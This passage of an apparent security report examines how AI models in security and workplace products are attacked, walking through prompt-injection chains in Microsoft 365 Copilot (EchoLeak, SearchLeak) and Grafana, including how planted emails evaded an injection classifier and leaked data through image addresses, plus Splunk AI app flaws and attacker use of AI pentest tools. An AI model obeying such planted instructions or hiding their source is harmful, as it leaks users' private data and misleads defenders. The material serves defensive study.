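How much an attacker gains by fooling the model depends on what the product does with the model's verdict. In an invented example, 1,000 malicious packages arrive, the ordinary detectors catch 950 of them, and planted text makes the model pass half of the packages it reads. The example assumes that the model does as well on the packages the other detectors miss as on those they catch.

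- If an alarm from either the model or the other detectors is enough to block a package, only half of the 50 missed by the others get through, which is 25.
- If the model decides alone, 500 get through.
- If the other detectors raise alarms and the model can close them, it wrongly closes 475, and the 50 that raised no alarm also get through, for a total of 525.

Triage products use the last arrangement when they close alerts automatically, and Canale's simulated SOC used it too. Having several detectors doesn't protect a customer if the model can override them all, though it may make the customer feel safe.

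The attack can still do harm in the first arrangement. Traditional engines had not detected the scripts in VirusTotal's 2024 post, so misleading the model would have removed the only warning. Some products also combine many signs into one score, so a block of innocent text could push a borderline email below the threshold.

Security products need a separate rule for files that the AI model refuses to analyze. Cohen recommends sending them to other tools or to a person, which stops malware from passing unread. However, an attacker can then easily fill an analyst's queue with hundreds of harmless files, each containing a paragraph that triggers a refusal.

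Text aimed at an AI analyst can be evidence that the file containing it is malicious. Koi's scanner and Sublime's agent both used it as evidence, and ordinary invoices rarely contain instructions for a language model. But a scanner that blocked every file with such text would also block security tools that include sample attacks for testing. Google's search had a similar problem, as it kept finding articles about prompt injection.

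## How security and workplace assistants leak data

The phishers and malware authors in those cases wanted a wrong verdict, which only requires the model to accept the planted text. Other attackers want to steal the data that an assistant has read. For that, the assistant must also have access to data worth stealing and a way to send it out.

### Three conditions for theft

A system is open to data theft by prompt injection when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and has some way to send data out. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, applied it to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and said that a dozen products had already had similar flaws.

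Data often leaks through images. When a chat window displays an image, the browser requests it from whatever address the model wrote, and an address can have extra text at the end. If the model writes an address on the attacker's server and adds a password to it, the browser sends the password to that server when it tries to load the image, even if no image exists there. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. A web address can't hold a whole mailbox, but it can easily hold a password or a short list of servers.

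A SOC assistant meets the first condition because it has to read private data to be useful. Some of that data is more useful to an attacker than ordinary business files. An attacker can use a list of machines with unpatched vulnerabilities to choose the next target. Logs sometimes contain credentials, such as when someone types a password into the username field or an application records a whole request along with its access key. An intruder who reads notes on a live investigation could learn which compromised machines the defenders have found and move to the others.

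It also meets the second condition, because reading attackers' emails and log lines is part of its job. Vendors have the most choice over the third. An assistant that shows one analyst a plain-text summary, without links or images, gives an attacker hardly any way to receive data. The attacker has several ways if the assistant displays images, opens web pages or writes to tickets that outsiders can read. Data can also leave through the product's normal work, as when Anthropic's code reviewer published stolen credentials as a security finding.

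Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. The attacks on verdicts remain possible unless the second condition is removed, because an attacker who wants an alert closed needs only that one.

### Three published cases

Researchers have published complete attack chains of this kind for two parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Grafana, a monitoring product. All three attacks sent the data out in an image URL.

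| Flaw | Entry point | What the victim had to do | Way out | Fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), disclosed June 2025 | An email from outside | Ask Copilot a question that brought up the email | Image request passed on by Microsoft Teams | Microsoft changed its own servers by May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| GrafanaGhost, disclosed April 2026 | Text in a log entry | Disputed | Image request straight to the attacker's server | Grafana Labs corrected its image display | None, according to Grafana Labs |
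| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), disclosed June 2026 | A link to a genuine Microsoft page | Click the link | Image request passed on by Bing | Microsoft changed its own servers by mid-June 2026 | None reported |

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant. When an employee asks it something, it searches their mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Willison's note takes its title from the original report on EchoLeak by Itay Ravia (2025), of the security company Aim. The attack had five steps:

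1. The attacker emailed an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injection, but the email got past it by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search returned the email along with internal documents.
3. The email's instructions made the model choose the most sensitive information in its context and add it to an image address. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them.
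4. The browser would load images only from an approved list of domains. One of them belonged to a Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.
5. The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't name it as a source.

The second step could easily fail, because an email about one subject comes up only when someone asks about that subject. Ravia's team therefore wrote a long email with sections on common workplace topics and repeated the instructions in each. Search systems often split long documents and compare each piece with the question, so each section gave the email another chance to match. The team also considered misspelling words at random. In a test with an OpenAI model that turns text into numbers for searching, a misspelled text was less similar to its original than two unrelated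 topics were to each other. Ravia expected a language model to still understand the misspelled text. But the team didn't know which search model Copilot used, so it relied on the email without misspellings. Ravia reports that this email worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" vulnerability because the employee never had to click on anything from the attacker, though they did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, which is a modest assumption when their employer pays for it.

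The employee's question also affected what the attacker could get. Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation, the documents Copilot had fetched and the names of the user and organisation. Reddy and Gujral also say the email could make Copilot retrieve internal files, but Ravia's description doesn't establish that. It is safer to assume that the attacker could take only what was already in Copilot's context.

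*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw found in February 2024 in Copilot, the same product EchoLeak affected. A phishing email made Copilot search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The victim had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak required no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw that July. Reddy and Gujral therefore also overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

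Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim's Ravia says that customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. Aim has a reason to stress this because it sells protection against such attacks, but the filters that failed were Microsoft's.

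According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's changes reportedly included options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some situations. These options weaken the second condition but make answers less complete. A SOC could hardly use them to investigate phishing, since the analyst wants to ask about the outside email.

### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found another chain in the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches company data. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) explains that the search page's address could include a search phrase, which Copilot followed as an instruction. An attacker could put instructions in a link to the genuine Microsoft site and send it by email or chat. Filters that look for suspicious domains would probably let the link through.

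Once the victim clicked, the attacker's text reached Copilot as though the victim had typed it. Unlike the indirect injections in logs and emails, SearchLeak put its instructions in the user's question, which an assistant is supposed to follow. Treating retrieved documents as untrusted would therefore not have stopped it.

In Varonis's example, Copilot searched the mailbox, took the title of an email and wrote it into an image address. Microsoft had a protection that turned any such code in the answer into harmless text, but it took effect only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it requested the image before the protection took effect.

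The approved list of domains should still have blocked the request, but it included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so Bing contacted the attacker's server. A list of trusted domains gives little protection if a service on it will relay requests to any server. Bing was already on the approved list that Ravia published in 2025. Microsoft had repaired the chain that went through Teams, but Bing, which could relay requests in the same way, was still on the list a year later.

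SearchLeak needed a click from the victim, but it let the attacker choose what Copilot searched for. Copilot could search everything the victim had access to, so Varonis lists emails, login codes, calendar entries, salary information and acquisition plans among the data that could be stolen. The instructions Varonis published take only the title of one email. Some services put login codes in the title, but these usually expire within minutes, so an attacker would have to request one and get the click soon afterwards. Varonis's claim about whole documents is plausible, but its written account doesn't demonstrate it.

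Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), issued on 4 June, classes the flaw as command injection, in which a program treats supplied text as a command. Microsoft rated the flaw critical but gave it a numerical score of only 6.5, as The Hacker News points out in its 2026 article on SearchLeak.

ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* says there were no reports of attackers using SearchLeak. This is weaker than the assurance about EchoLeak, where Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. However, SearchLeak would have left better traces than EchoLeak because its instructions were in the link itself. Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain code or mention image addresses.

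Microsoft made both repairs on its own servers, and its *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, about another flaw in the same product, likewise requires no action from customers. Server-side repairs protect all customers at once, including companies that are slow to install updates, but customers then can't test the old version to learn how exposed they were.

### GrafanaGhost

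Grafana is a monitoring product that displays charts and logs about a company's computer systems, and its AI assistant can read them. Though it isn't a security product, its logs resemble those in a SIEM, so GrafanaGhost is the closest of the three cases to what a SOC would face.

The security company Noma disclosed the flaw in April 2026. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, the attacker used a specially written web address to put outside text into the victim's log entries. The assistant's model at first detected the planted instructions and did not follow them, but Noma then found a keyword that made the same kind of instruction look legitimate. When the assistant tried to display an image, Grafana's software checked the image's address. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* explains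 that the check wrongly treated an old style of web address as an internal path, so the browser sent the request, with company data attached, to the attacker.

Noma says all of this happened "with zero user interaction". Grafana Labs, which makes the product, confirms the bug in the image display but disputes nearly everything else. Its chief information security officer, Joe McManus, told reporters that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after it had pointed them out.

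Noma's claim is hard to accept literally. SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* reports that the attack took place when a user interacted with a log entry. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma replied to Grafana that the attack took fewer than two steps, which could still mean one. If Noma is right that browsing logs was enough, GrafanaGhost was about as dangerous as EchoLeak, where the victim did something ordinary and saw no warning. If McManus is right, the attack needed a user who ignored the assistant's warnings, which few attackers could count on.

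Grafana's position also has a weakness, because McManus said there was no reasonable way to trigger the exploit but also described what a user would have to do to trigger it. The two companies may have been describing different attempts, since the assistant refused Noma's first instructions but, by Noma's account, did not refuse its later ones. A full record of one successful run, including every message the user typed and every warning the assistant gave, would settle most of the dispute. Without one, it is established that the image check was faulty, but not that data could be stolen without the user noticing.

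McManus said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug, and said no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, the service that Grafana Labs hosts. Many companies run the open-source software themselves, and the statement about leaked data does not cover them.

Bradley Smith, deputy chief information security officer at BeyondTrust, told SecurityWeek that the danger depended on each customer's setup, including whether the AI features were on and whether the customer restricted outbound connections. Such restrictions could have helped here because the browser contacted the attacker's server directly. They would have done much less against EchoLeak or SearchLeak, where the victim's browser contacted only Microsoft, which no company that uses Microsoft 365 can block.

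### What carries over to Security Copilot

EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected only Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they are evidence about Microsoft's general assistant and not about its security product, Security Copilot. Neither Aim nor Varonis reports testing Security Copilot.

Security Copilot meets the first two of Willison's conditions at least as fully as Microsoft 365 Copilot does, because it also works with private records and its phishing agent reads attackers' emails by design.

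The same bugs may not exist in Security Copilot. EchoLeak depended on a link filter and a list of approved domains, and SearchLeak on a search page that took instructions from its own URL, so an attacker would need equivalent gaps in Security Copilot's interface. A buyer could ask Microsoft whether the product displays images from other sites, whether a link can submit a question to it, and whether it removes dangerous code before or after the browser displays an answer.

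Security teams also face a more direct risk that doesn't depend on Security Copilot. If analysts discuss a live incident in Teams or email each other a list of vulnerable servers, Microsoft 365 Copilot can find that material for them. A flaw like SearchLeak could have exposed the investigation through the office assistant, even if the company had protected its security tools well.

### Leaks without an attacker

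Assistants can also reveal confidential material when nobody has planted anything. The most common reason is probably that people have access to more than they need. Suppose someone in personnel saves a file about a disciplinary case in a folder the whole company can open. Few people would find it by browsing, but an employee who asks an assistant about the colleague involved may get a summary of it in seconds. This doesn't break any access rules, because the employee was already allowed to open the file.

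Running every search with the user's own permissions, as Splunk's MCP server does, therefore limits leaks only as well as the company has set those permissions. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT recommended reviewing them. Permissions are hard to restrict for SOC analysts, who need broad access to investigate anyone in the company. An analyst can also leak data by pasting the assistant's summary into a ticket, where everyone who can read the ticket will see it, including people who couldn't have opened the original log.

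Companies try to control some of this with data loss rules, which recognise confidential material by its label or contents and restrict what people and software can do with it. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot made it summarise emails that such rules should have protected. The fault involved no attacker and required only one of Willison's conditions, access to private data. A summary does less harm if the reader could already open the email than if it goes to a stranger. Even so, a company that had set the rule to keep those emails out of Copilot didn't get the protection it relied on, and checking employees' permissions would not have revealed the problem.

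The vendor receives data too. Microsoft's policy is not to train Security Copilot's models on customers' data, which removes the worry that one customer's secrets might turn up in another's answers. But a promise about training doesn't cover how long a vendor stores questions and answers, in which country, or which of its staff can read them. Stored conversations could be sensitive, since an analyst's questions during an incident show what the SOC knows and what it has missed. The CrowdStrike analysts whose decisions trained Charlotte presumably judged customers' alerts, so a buyer should check whether the contract lets CrowdStrike train on the buyer's alerts.

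Connectors also send data to another company. If an analyst uses Claude Code to search logs in Splunk, the results go into a prompt for Anthropic's model, so both companies' terms apply to that text. Which of Anthropic's terms apply may depend on whether the analyst used a business or personal account, because AI companies often have different terms for each.

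## Ordinary software flaws in the AI parts of security platforms

GrafanaGhost and SearchLeak began with planted text, but both also relied on mistakes in ordinary code, such as a check that misread an image address. A vendor that adds a model to a security platform also adds web interfaces, stored passwords, settings and permission checks, and programmers make mistakes in these as they do in other software. Someone with a login can exploit some of these flaws without prompt injection, by sending a request that the software should refuse but accepts.

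Splunk's advisories are a useful record of such flaws because they usually give the cause, the access an attacker needs, the severity score and the version that fixes the problem. They also provide evidence about a security vendor's shipped products, which most of the experiments with logs and agents do not.

### What Splunk's two AI apps do

Customers add both apps to their Splunk platform. The MCP Server app lets an outside agent use Splunk's data with the permissions of the agent's user. One of the app's tools accepts a search written in SPL, Splunk's search language, and returns the results.

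The AI Toolkit grew out of Splunk's Machine Learning Toolkit, which trains statistical models on Splunk data, for example to spot unusual logins. The AI Toolkit now also runs agents, but some of its flaws are in the older machine learning functions and have little to do with language models.

A person's Splunk role should determine what they can do in either app. The "admin" role allows control of the platform, the "power" role gives some extra rights, and the "user" role covers ordinary searching. Companies can add narrower roles, such as one for contractors. Parts of the AI Toolkit can also act with the platform's own credentials, which carry far more rights than most users have.

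### December 2025 to June 2026

The MCP Server app checks searches against a list of permitted SPL commands. On 3 December, Splunk (2025) disclosed that anyone with access to the search tool could run a forbidden command by putting it in a sub-search (a search inside another search). The flaw, CVE-2025-20381, scored 5.4. Splunk fixed it in version 0.2.4, two months before it released the app to all customers.

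A person probably gained little from this flaw, since they could have typed many of the same commands into Splunk directly. The list matters more when a model writes the searches, because the list limits what the model can do if planted text misleads it. Splunk scored the risk from a user and didn't score that case separately.

On 15 April, Splunk (2026) disclosed that the MCP Server app exposed users' session and authorisation tokens in Splunk's internal logs. These tokens show that a user has logged in, so anyone who copies a valid one may be able to act as that user. Reading the tokens required access to the log files on the server or to the internal index, which only administrators have by default. Version 1.0.3 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-20205, which has a severity score of 7.2. According to SecurityWeek, Splunk did not mention anyone exploiting it.

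An administrator already has wide access, but could use another person's token to act under that person's name. A company may also have let other staff read the internal logs to troubleshoot, and Splunk advised customers to restrict that access. If one of those people asked an agent to search the logs, the tokens could be included in the prompt and sent to the company that runs the model.

On 20 May, Splunk (2026) disclosed that a setting that ships with the AI Toolkit could weaken the filters companies use to restrict what people can search. Suppose a company lets contractors see only logs from its Paris office, and builds their role on top of the standard user role. If both roles have a filter, Splunk shows the contractors any record that passes either one, even if it isn't from Paris.

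The toolkit added a filter to the user role, apparently to hide the agents' history. If the filter does this by allowing everything else, the contractors can now see all other data. One of Splunk's workarounds was to delete the filter, but then every user could search the agent history unless an administrator restricted it separately. Version 5.7.3 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-20238, which had a severity score of 6.5.

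On 17 June, Splunk (2026) disclosed that the toolkit's default settings let its agents contact any internet domain. A user without the "admin" or "power" role could make the toolkit send a request, possibly containing company data, to an attacker's server. (SecurityWeek reported the opposite, that the attacker needed one of those roles.) The flaw, CVE-2026-20265, had a severity score of only 4.3. Version 5.7.4 fixed it. Customers who couldn't upgrade could list approved domains instead, but they had to make sure enforcement was on, or the toolkit would ignore the list.

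The same version fixed CVE-2026-20266, which scored 9.1. Splunk (2026) traces the flaw, which doesn't involve a model, to a helper program for reading settings. The program built operating system commands by pasting values into text, so an administrator could supply a value that the system would run as a command. SQL injection results from the same mistake in building database queries.

### The August 2026 release

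On 19 August, Splunk (2026) published 17 flaws in five of its apps, including nine in the AI Toolkit and one in the MCP Server app. The table lists the nine AI Toolkit flaws, all of which an attacker could exploit without the admin role. Containers, which appear twice in the table, are packages of software that run separately from the rest of the system.

| Flaw | Score | Who could exploit it | Cause |
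|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-76391 | 8.3 | A user without the power or admin role | The toolkit ran the user's searches with a system token |
| CVE-2026-76392 | 5.4 | A user without the power or admin role | The toolkit used default or predictable passwords for connected containers |
| CVE-2026-76393 | 5.9 | A user who can upload models | The toolkit could confuse two simultaneous uploads with the same name |
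| CVE-2026-76394 | 8.3 | A user without the power or admin role | The toolkit didn't check permissions on requests to control containers and change connections |
| CVE-2026-76395 | 8.8 | A user with the power role | The toolkit could run code hidden in a model file |
| CVE-2026-76396 | 7.5 | A user who can schedule searches | Splunk hadn't marked a command that loads model files as risky |
| CVE-2026-76397 | 8.1 | A user with the power role | The toolkit let values in a request widen access to other users' experiment records |
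| CVE-2026-76398 | 4.3 | A user without the power or admin role | The toolkit deleted another user's records before checking permission |
| CVE-2026-76399 | 8.1 | A user with the power role | The role could edit scheduled searches that ran with their owner's permissions |

Six of the nine flaws are authorisation or permission failures. The other three are the predictable passwords, the confused uploads and the code hidden in model files. Splunk doesn't describe any of the nine as prompt injection, and only CVE-2026-76391 is clearly in a feature for agents. The release is therefore good evidence of weak permission checks in the software around AI, but it provides almost no evidence of how easily Splunk's models can be misled.

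Some of the mistakes are very simple. In CVE-2026-76398, the toolkit ran the right check, but only after the deletion. In CVE-2026-76394, several parts of the toolkit accepted requests without checking whether the user had permission to make them.

The flaw with hidden code is more specific to machine learning. Software saves a trained model as a file and later rebuilds the model from it, a step called deserialisation. Python's "pickle" format allows the file to contain instructions that run while the software rebuilds the model. The toolkit didn't guard against pickle content in one kind of numerical table, so someone who loaded a specially written model could run code on the Splunk server, even if the model's answers were all correct. An attacker without a login might still succeed by persuading a power user to load a model from the internet, although Splunk describes only the user as the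 attacker.

CVE-2026-76404, the flaw in the MCP Server app, was also a deserialisation error. The part of the app that manages credentials rebuilt stored data without checking that it was the expected type. Someone with the admin role could use this to run commands on the operating system. The flaw scored 9.1, and version 1.2.1 fixed it.

Version 6.0.0 of the AI Toolkit fixed seven of the nine flaws, but CVE-2026-76398 and CVE-2026-76399 also affected 6.0.0, so customers needed 6.0.1. Those who couldn't upgrade could turn the toolkit off, but they would lose its search commands and models. Splunk warned that other apps that depend on those models might also stop working.

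### How a low-privileged search got full rights

CVE-2026-76391 shows how a small mistake can defeat a platform's whole system of permissions. Suppose a contractor's account allows them to search only printer logs:

1. The contractor logs in and receives a session key. Splunk uses the key to identify them and look up their permissions.
2. The contractor sends a search through Agent Run History, the feature that records what agents have done. The request includes their session key.
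3. The code behind Agent Run History replaces the contractor's key with a system token.
4. Splunk's search software checks the token, finds that the system has full rights, and returns logs from the payroll server.

The permission check in the last step works as designed, but it checks the wrong identity. The contractor could also read or delete other people's search jobs. In a SOC, someone with a stolen junior account might be able to see what investigators were searching for and interfere with their searches.

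Agent Run History acted as a confused deputy because it let the contractor use its rights. Programs often need more rights than their users. A program that changes passwords, for instance, has to write to a store that its users can't open. Such a program must check each request itself, because the platform will approve any request made with the program's credentials.

A feature like Agent Run History can be designed safely in two ways. It can keep using the user's key for every search the user controls, or it can use the system token only for a fixed search that the user can't alter. Either would be an ordinary code change, a kind of repair that David C thinks isn't possible for a model.

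The same weakness appears in CVE-2026-76399. A scheduled search runs with its owner's permissions, and the toolkit let users with the power role rewrite some of those searches and so run their own search with the owner's permissions. The weakness isn't unique to AI. An app in the same release that supplies threat information from Cisco's Talos research group had a flaw, scored 8.8, that let a user choose where Splunk sent a request containing its own credentials.

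### Why a 9.1 may matter less than an 8.3

CVE-2026-76404 has a higher score than CVE-2026-76391, even though an attacker needs the admin role to exploit it. CVSS takes this requirement into account, but other factors can outweigh it. Splunk rated the April token leak and the MCP Server flaw identically on every measure except whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software. The token leak scored 7.2, while the MCP Server flaw scored 9.1 because it also gives access to the underlying operating system.

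An administrator can already read the logs, change settings and install apps, so CVE-2026-76404 may add little to what they can do. CVE-2026-76391 gives much of that power to people who aren't supposed to have it, and they usually far outnumber administrators. In a hypothetical company with three administrators and 200 other users, if each account has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an attacker has about a 3% chance of getting at least one administrator's account and an 87% chance of getting at least one of the others. The access a flaw requires can therefore matter more than a difference of 0.8 in the score.

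The flaw, rated 9.1 for severity, matters more in a company where one team administers Splunk and another controls the servers it runs on, because it gives Splunk administrators, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, access to those servers.

Official summaries can hide differences between products' flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Splunk security advisory (AV26-838)* (2026), published two days after the August release, lists the MCP Server app by name but covers the AI Toolkit only under a general entry for apps and add-ons. A hurried reader could have updated the MCP Server app, which had one flaw that only administrators could exploit, and overlooked the AI Toolkit, which had nine that other users could exploit. In June, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) had described the toolkit update as critical, when one of the flaws scored 9.1.

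A flaw that attackers can exploit without logging in is more urgent than either kind, as one elsewhere in Splunk's platform showed that month. Help Net Security's *Unauthenticated RCE in Splunk Enterprise under active attack (CVE-2026-20253)* (2026) describes a database service that accepted requests to create or empty files without requiring credentials. Splunk released patches on 10 June. By 19 June, Splunk and the security company Resecurity had confirmed attacks, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had ordered federal civilian agencies to act by 21 June. An intruder who controls Splunk can read or delete security data, steal stored passwords and hide further activity from the SOC. This flaw was outside Splunk's AI features, but a comparable flaw in an AI app could have the same consequences.

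OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20266* (2026) lists exploitation as "none" for the June command injection in the AI Toolkit and describes it as hard to automate. CISA's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2026-76398* (2026) also lists no exploitation of the AI Toolkit flaw that deleted records too early. But OpenCVE's copy dates from the day Splunk disclosed the command injection, so it doesn't rule out later attacks.

### What the number of flaws can tell a buyer

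In November, Splunk fixed four flaws in a third product, Splunk AI Assistant, which helps people write searches. The most severe scored 8.1, and customers had to have version 2.0.0 to get the fixes. The same day, Splunk listed 146 flaws in its own products, including 59 in SOAR, its product for automating responses, and 42 in an advisory for Enterprise Security, its main SIEM product. The four in AI Assistant were under 3% of the total, although some of the other products may also contain AI features.

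This doesn't mean that AI Assistant was safer. It may have far less code than the older products, and nobody can calculate a meaningful flaw rate without knowing how much code Splunk examined. Splunk also changes how it counts flaws. In October, it grouped the flaws it had found internally in Splunk Enterprise and SOAR by type and gave each group one CVE, so a single CVE could cover several flaws.

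Comparisons with other vendors are even harder. If Elastic, Fortinet or CrowdStrike published fewer flaws in its AI features than Splunk, the reason could be better code, less searching or less disclosure. Products that run only on the vendor's servers also tend to get fewer CVEs. Microsoft assigned CVEs to EchoLeak and SearchLeak even though customers had nothing to install, but a vendor that fixed the same flaws without announcing them would have fewer on its public record without having a better product.

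### Flaws in other MCP servers

Akamai, which sells network and security services, looked for similar mistakes in about 300 official MCP servers. Its *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports vulnerabilities in the servers for the database products Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS. The Doris server was open to SQL injection. The mistakes in the other two included missing authentication and data that people could read without logging in. The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

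None of the three is a security product, but the researchers trace the problem to a design choice that affects every MCP server. Under the protocol, developers decide how the server logs in to the system behind it, where it stores credentials and which privileges it holds. Each vendor therefore has to build much of its own security. The researchers found three affected projects out of about 300, but an automated tool did much of the searching and could have missed others.

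An MCP server can also change when nobody has edited it, because it relies on packages that other people maintain, and the server's version number doesn't necessarily fix the versions of those packages. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of Corelight, which sells network security monitoring, found a server in his company's lab that ran with 15 different sets of packages over five weeks, even though it was set to one exact release. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including one that handles encryption.

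The cause was a launcher that downloaded the server's packages again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. It ignored the file that listed the exact versions the developers wanted. If an attacker had published a malicious version of one package during those weeks, the launcher could have installed it automatically. The servers on that workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the SIEM, and the malicious code would have had the same access. Corelight doesn't report that this happened, but the Shai-Hulud malware did reach MCP-themed packages in June 2026.

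Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup downloaded packages from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. Lagermann says that every administrator he has spoken to used at least one such server, but he doesn't say how many he asked.

Freezing the packages solved this problem in a small test. Corelight froze five servers and started them 457 times over two weeks, and the packages never changed. But frozen software doesn't receive security fixes either. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. A company that freezes an MCP server has to check for fixes and install them itself.

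### How planted text could combine with these flaws

In Splunk's descriptions, the attacker is usually a user with a login. But an agent also has a login, and an outsider may be able to influence the agent through a log entry. The outsider could then try to exploit a flaw through the agent without having an account.

A general developer tool had flaws that could work this way. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws that the security company Cyata discovered in a server for managing code. One let an agent create a code repository anywhere on the machine, another let it work outside its permitted folders, and the third passed unchecked text to a command. Together they could let an attacker read, delete or overwrite files. If the agent also had a second MCP server with access to files, the attacker could run commands. A malicious document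 in a code project could start the attack, so the attacker needed no credentials. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025 and removed one of the server's tools.

Splunk's advisories describe no similar combinations, so any involving its flaws are inferred. The easiest to imagine involves CVE-2026-20265. An agent in the AI Toolkit would read a log line with planted instructions, collect private data and send it to the attacker's domain. Splunk's score of 4.3 reflects limited harm from a user who already has a login, but for an outsider the open network connection would supply the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft. The model would still have to follow the planted instructions, and the agent would need access to data worth stealing.

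CVE-2025-20381 could also have helped an outsider who planted text that led an agent to write a forbidden search. The MCP Server app's command list should have blocked the search, but the flaw would have let the agent hide the forbidden command in a sub-search. CVE-2026-76391 would have been harder to reach, because the agent would have needed a tool that could send requests to Agent Run History. A coding agent that can run commands might have been able to send them, but an agent limited to the MCP server's search tool probably couldn't.

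These combinations also weaken the argument that flaws requiring an administrator matter less. An administrator who connects an agent to Splunk may give it their own permissions. Text planted in a log could then lead the agent to exploit a flaw that nominally requires the admin role, if the agent's tools allow the necessary request. To exploit CVE-2026-76404, the agent would also have to alter data stored by the app's credential manager, which makes the attack much less likely than a misleading summary. A company can avoid the risk by giving the agent a separate account with fewer rights.

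## Misuse of AI security tools by attackers and insiders

Attackers can sometimes misuse an AI security tool without deceiving the model or finding a bug. An AI tool for penetration testing will attack whatever system its user names, and it usually can't verify that the owner agreed. A company's assistant will answer anyone logged in to an account with access, including a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not prevent this misuse, because the request comes from the user, and the permission checks that Splunk had to repair would not prevent it either, because the account has permission.

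### Testing tools on criminal forums

Penetration testers need software that does what intruders do, and intruders have often used it too. *Cyberspike Villager* (Regalado and Rousseau, 2025) gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a tool for authorised testing that criminals and state-backed groups adopted. Newer tools add an AI model that chooses which programs to run and in what order, so the user needs less skill.

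HexStrike AI is a publicly available framework with more than 150 specialised agents. Check Point's *Partner POV HexStrike AI When LLMs Meet Zero Day Exploitation* reports that within hours of its release, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws. Some claimed that it cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to under ten minutes.

The posts that discussed using HexStrike named targets including Citrix NetScaler, equipment that manages companies' network traffic and remote logins. Check Point's evidence was screenshots of these posts by "alleged threat actors", according to iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. The posts show interest, but people on criminal forums have reasons to exaggerate. Citrix equipment was attacked at the time, but that doesn't show that anyone used HexStrike to do it.

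The claim was stated more firmly as it spread. The OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, states that use of the tool "directly led" to exploitation. An article listed in the entry has a more careful headline, saying that criminals were boasting of using it. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* reports HexStrike AI's reply that it had built the framework for defenders and researchers, but that purpose, even if true, doesn't control who downloads it.

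Villager is a penetration-testing tool that uses DeepSeek models to run a standard collection of hacking tools. A Chinese group called Cyberspike released it on PyPI on 23 July 2025. Regalado and Rousseau, of the AI security company Straiker, counted 10,030 downloads by the time they published on 11 September. The case against Villager relied partly on this count, and ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributed the downloads to "hackers" in its headline. But downloads may also have come from researchers, curious developers and automated systems that copy or scan new packages.

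The count averages about 200 downloads a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw "200+" every three days during their investigation. If both figures are right, many of the downloads came in an early burst. Curiosity and automated copying would explain that at least as well as a growing criminal following would.

They also say that finding Villager "in active use on VirusTotal" confirms that attackers have deployed such tools, but they describe no victim, and anyone can upload files to VirusTotal, including researchers. Their evidence about Villager's maker, Cyberspike, is more worrying. Cyberspike's earlier product contained the same program files as AsyncRAT, well-known software for secretly controlling other people's computers. Villager also erases its activity logs after 24 hours, although an honest tester would normally want to keep them for the client.

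### An attacker who had these tools

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group looking for money, who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in by trying common passwords on management pages that owners had left open to the internet, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The attacker used at least two commercial language models to help plan the attacks and write software.

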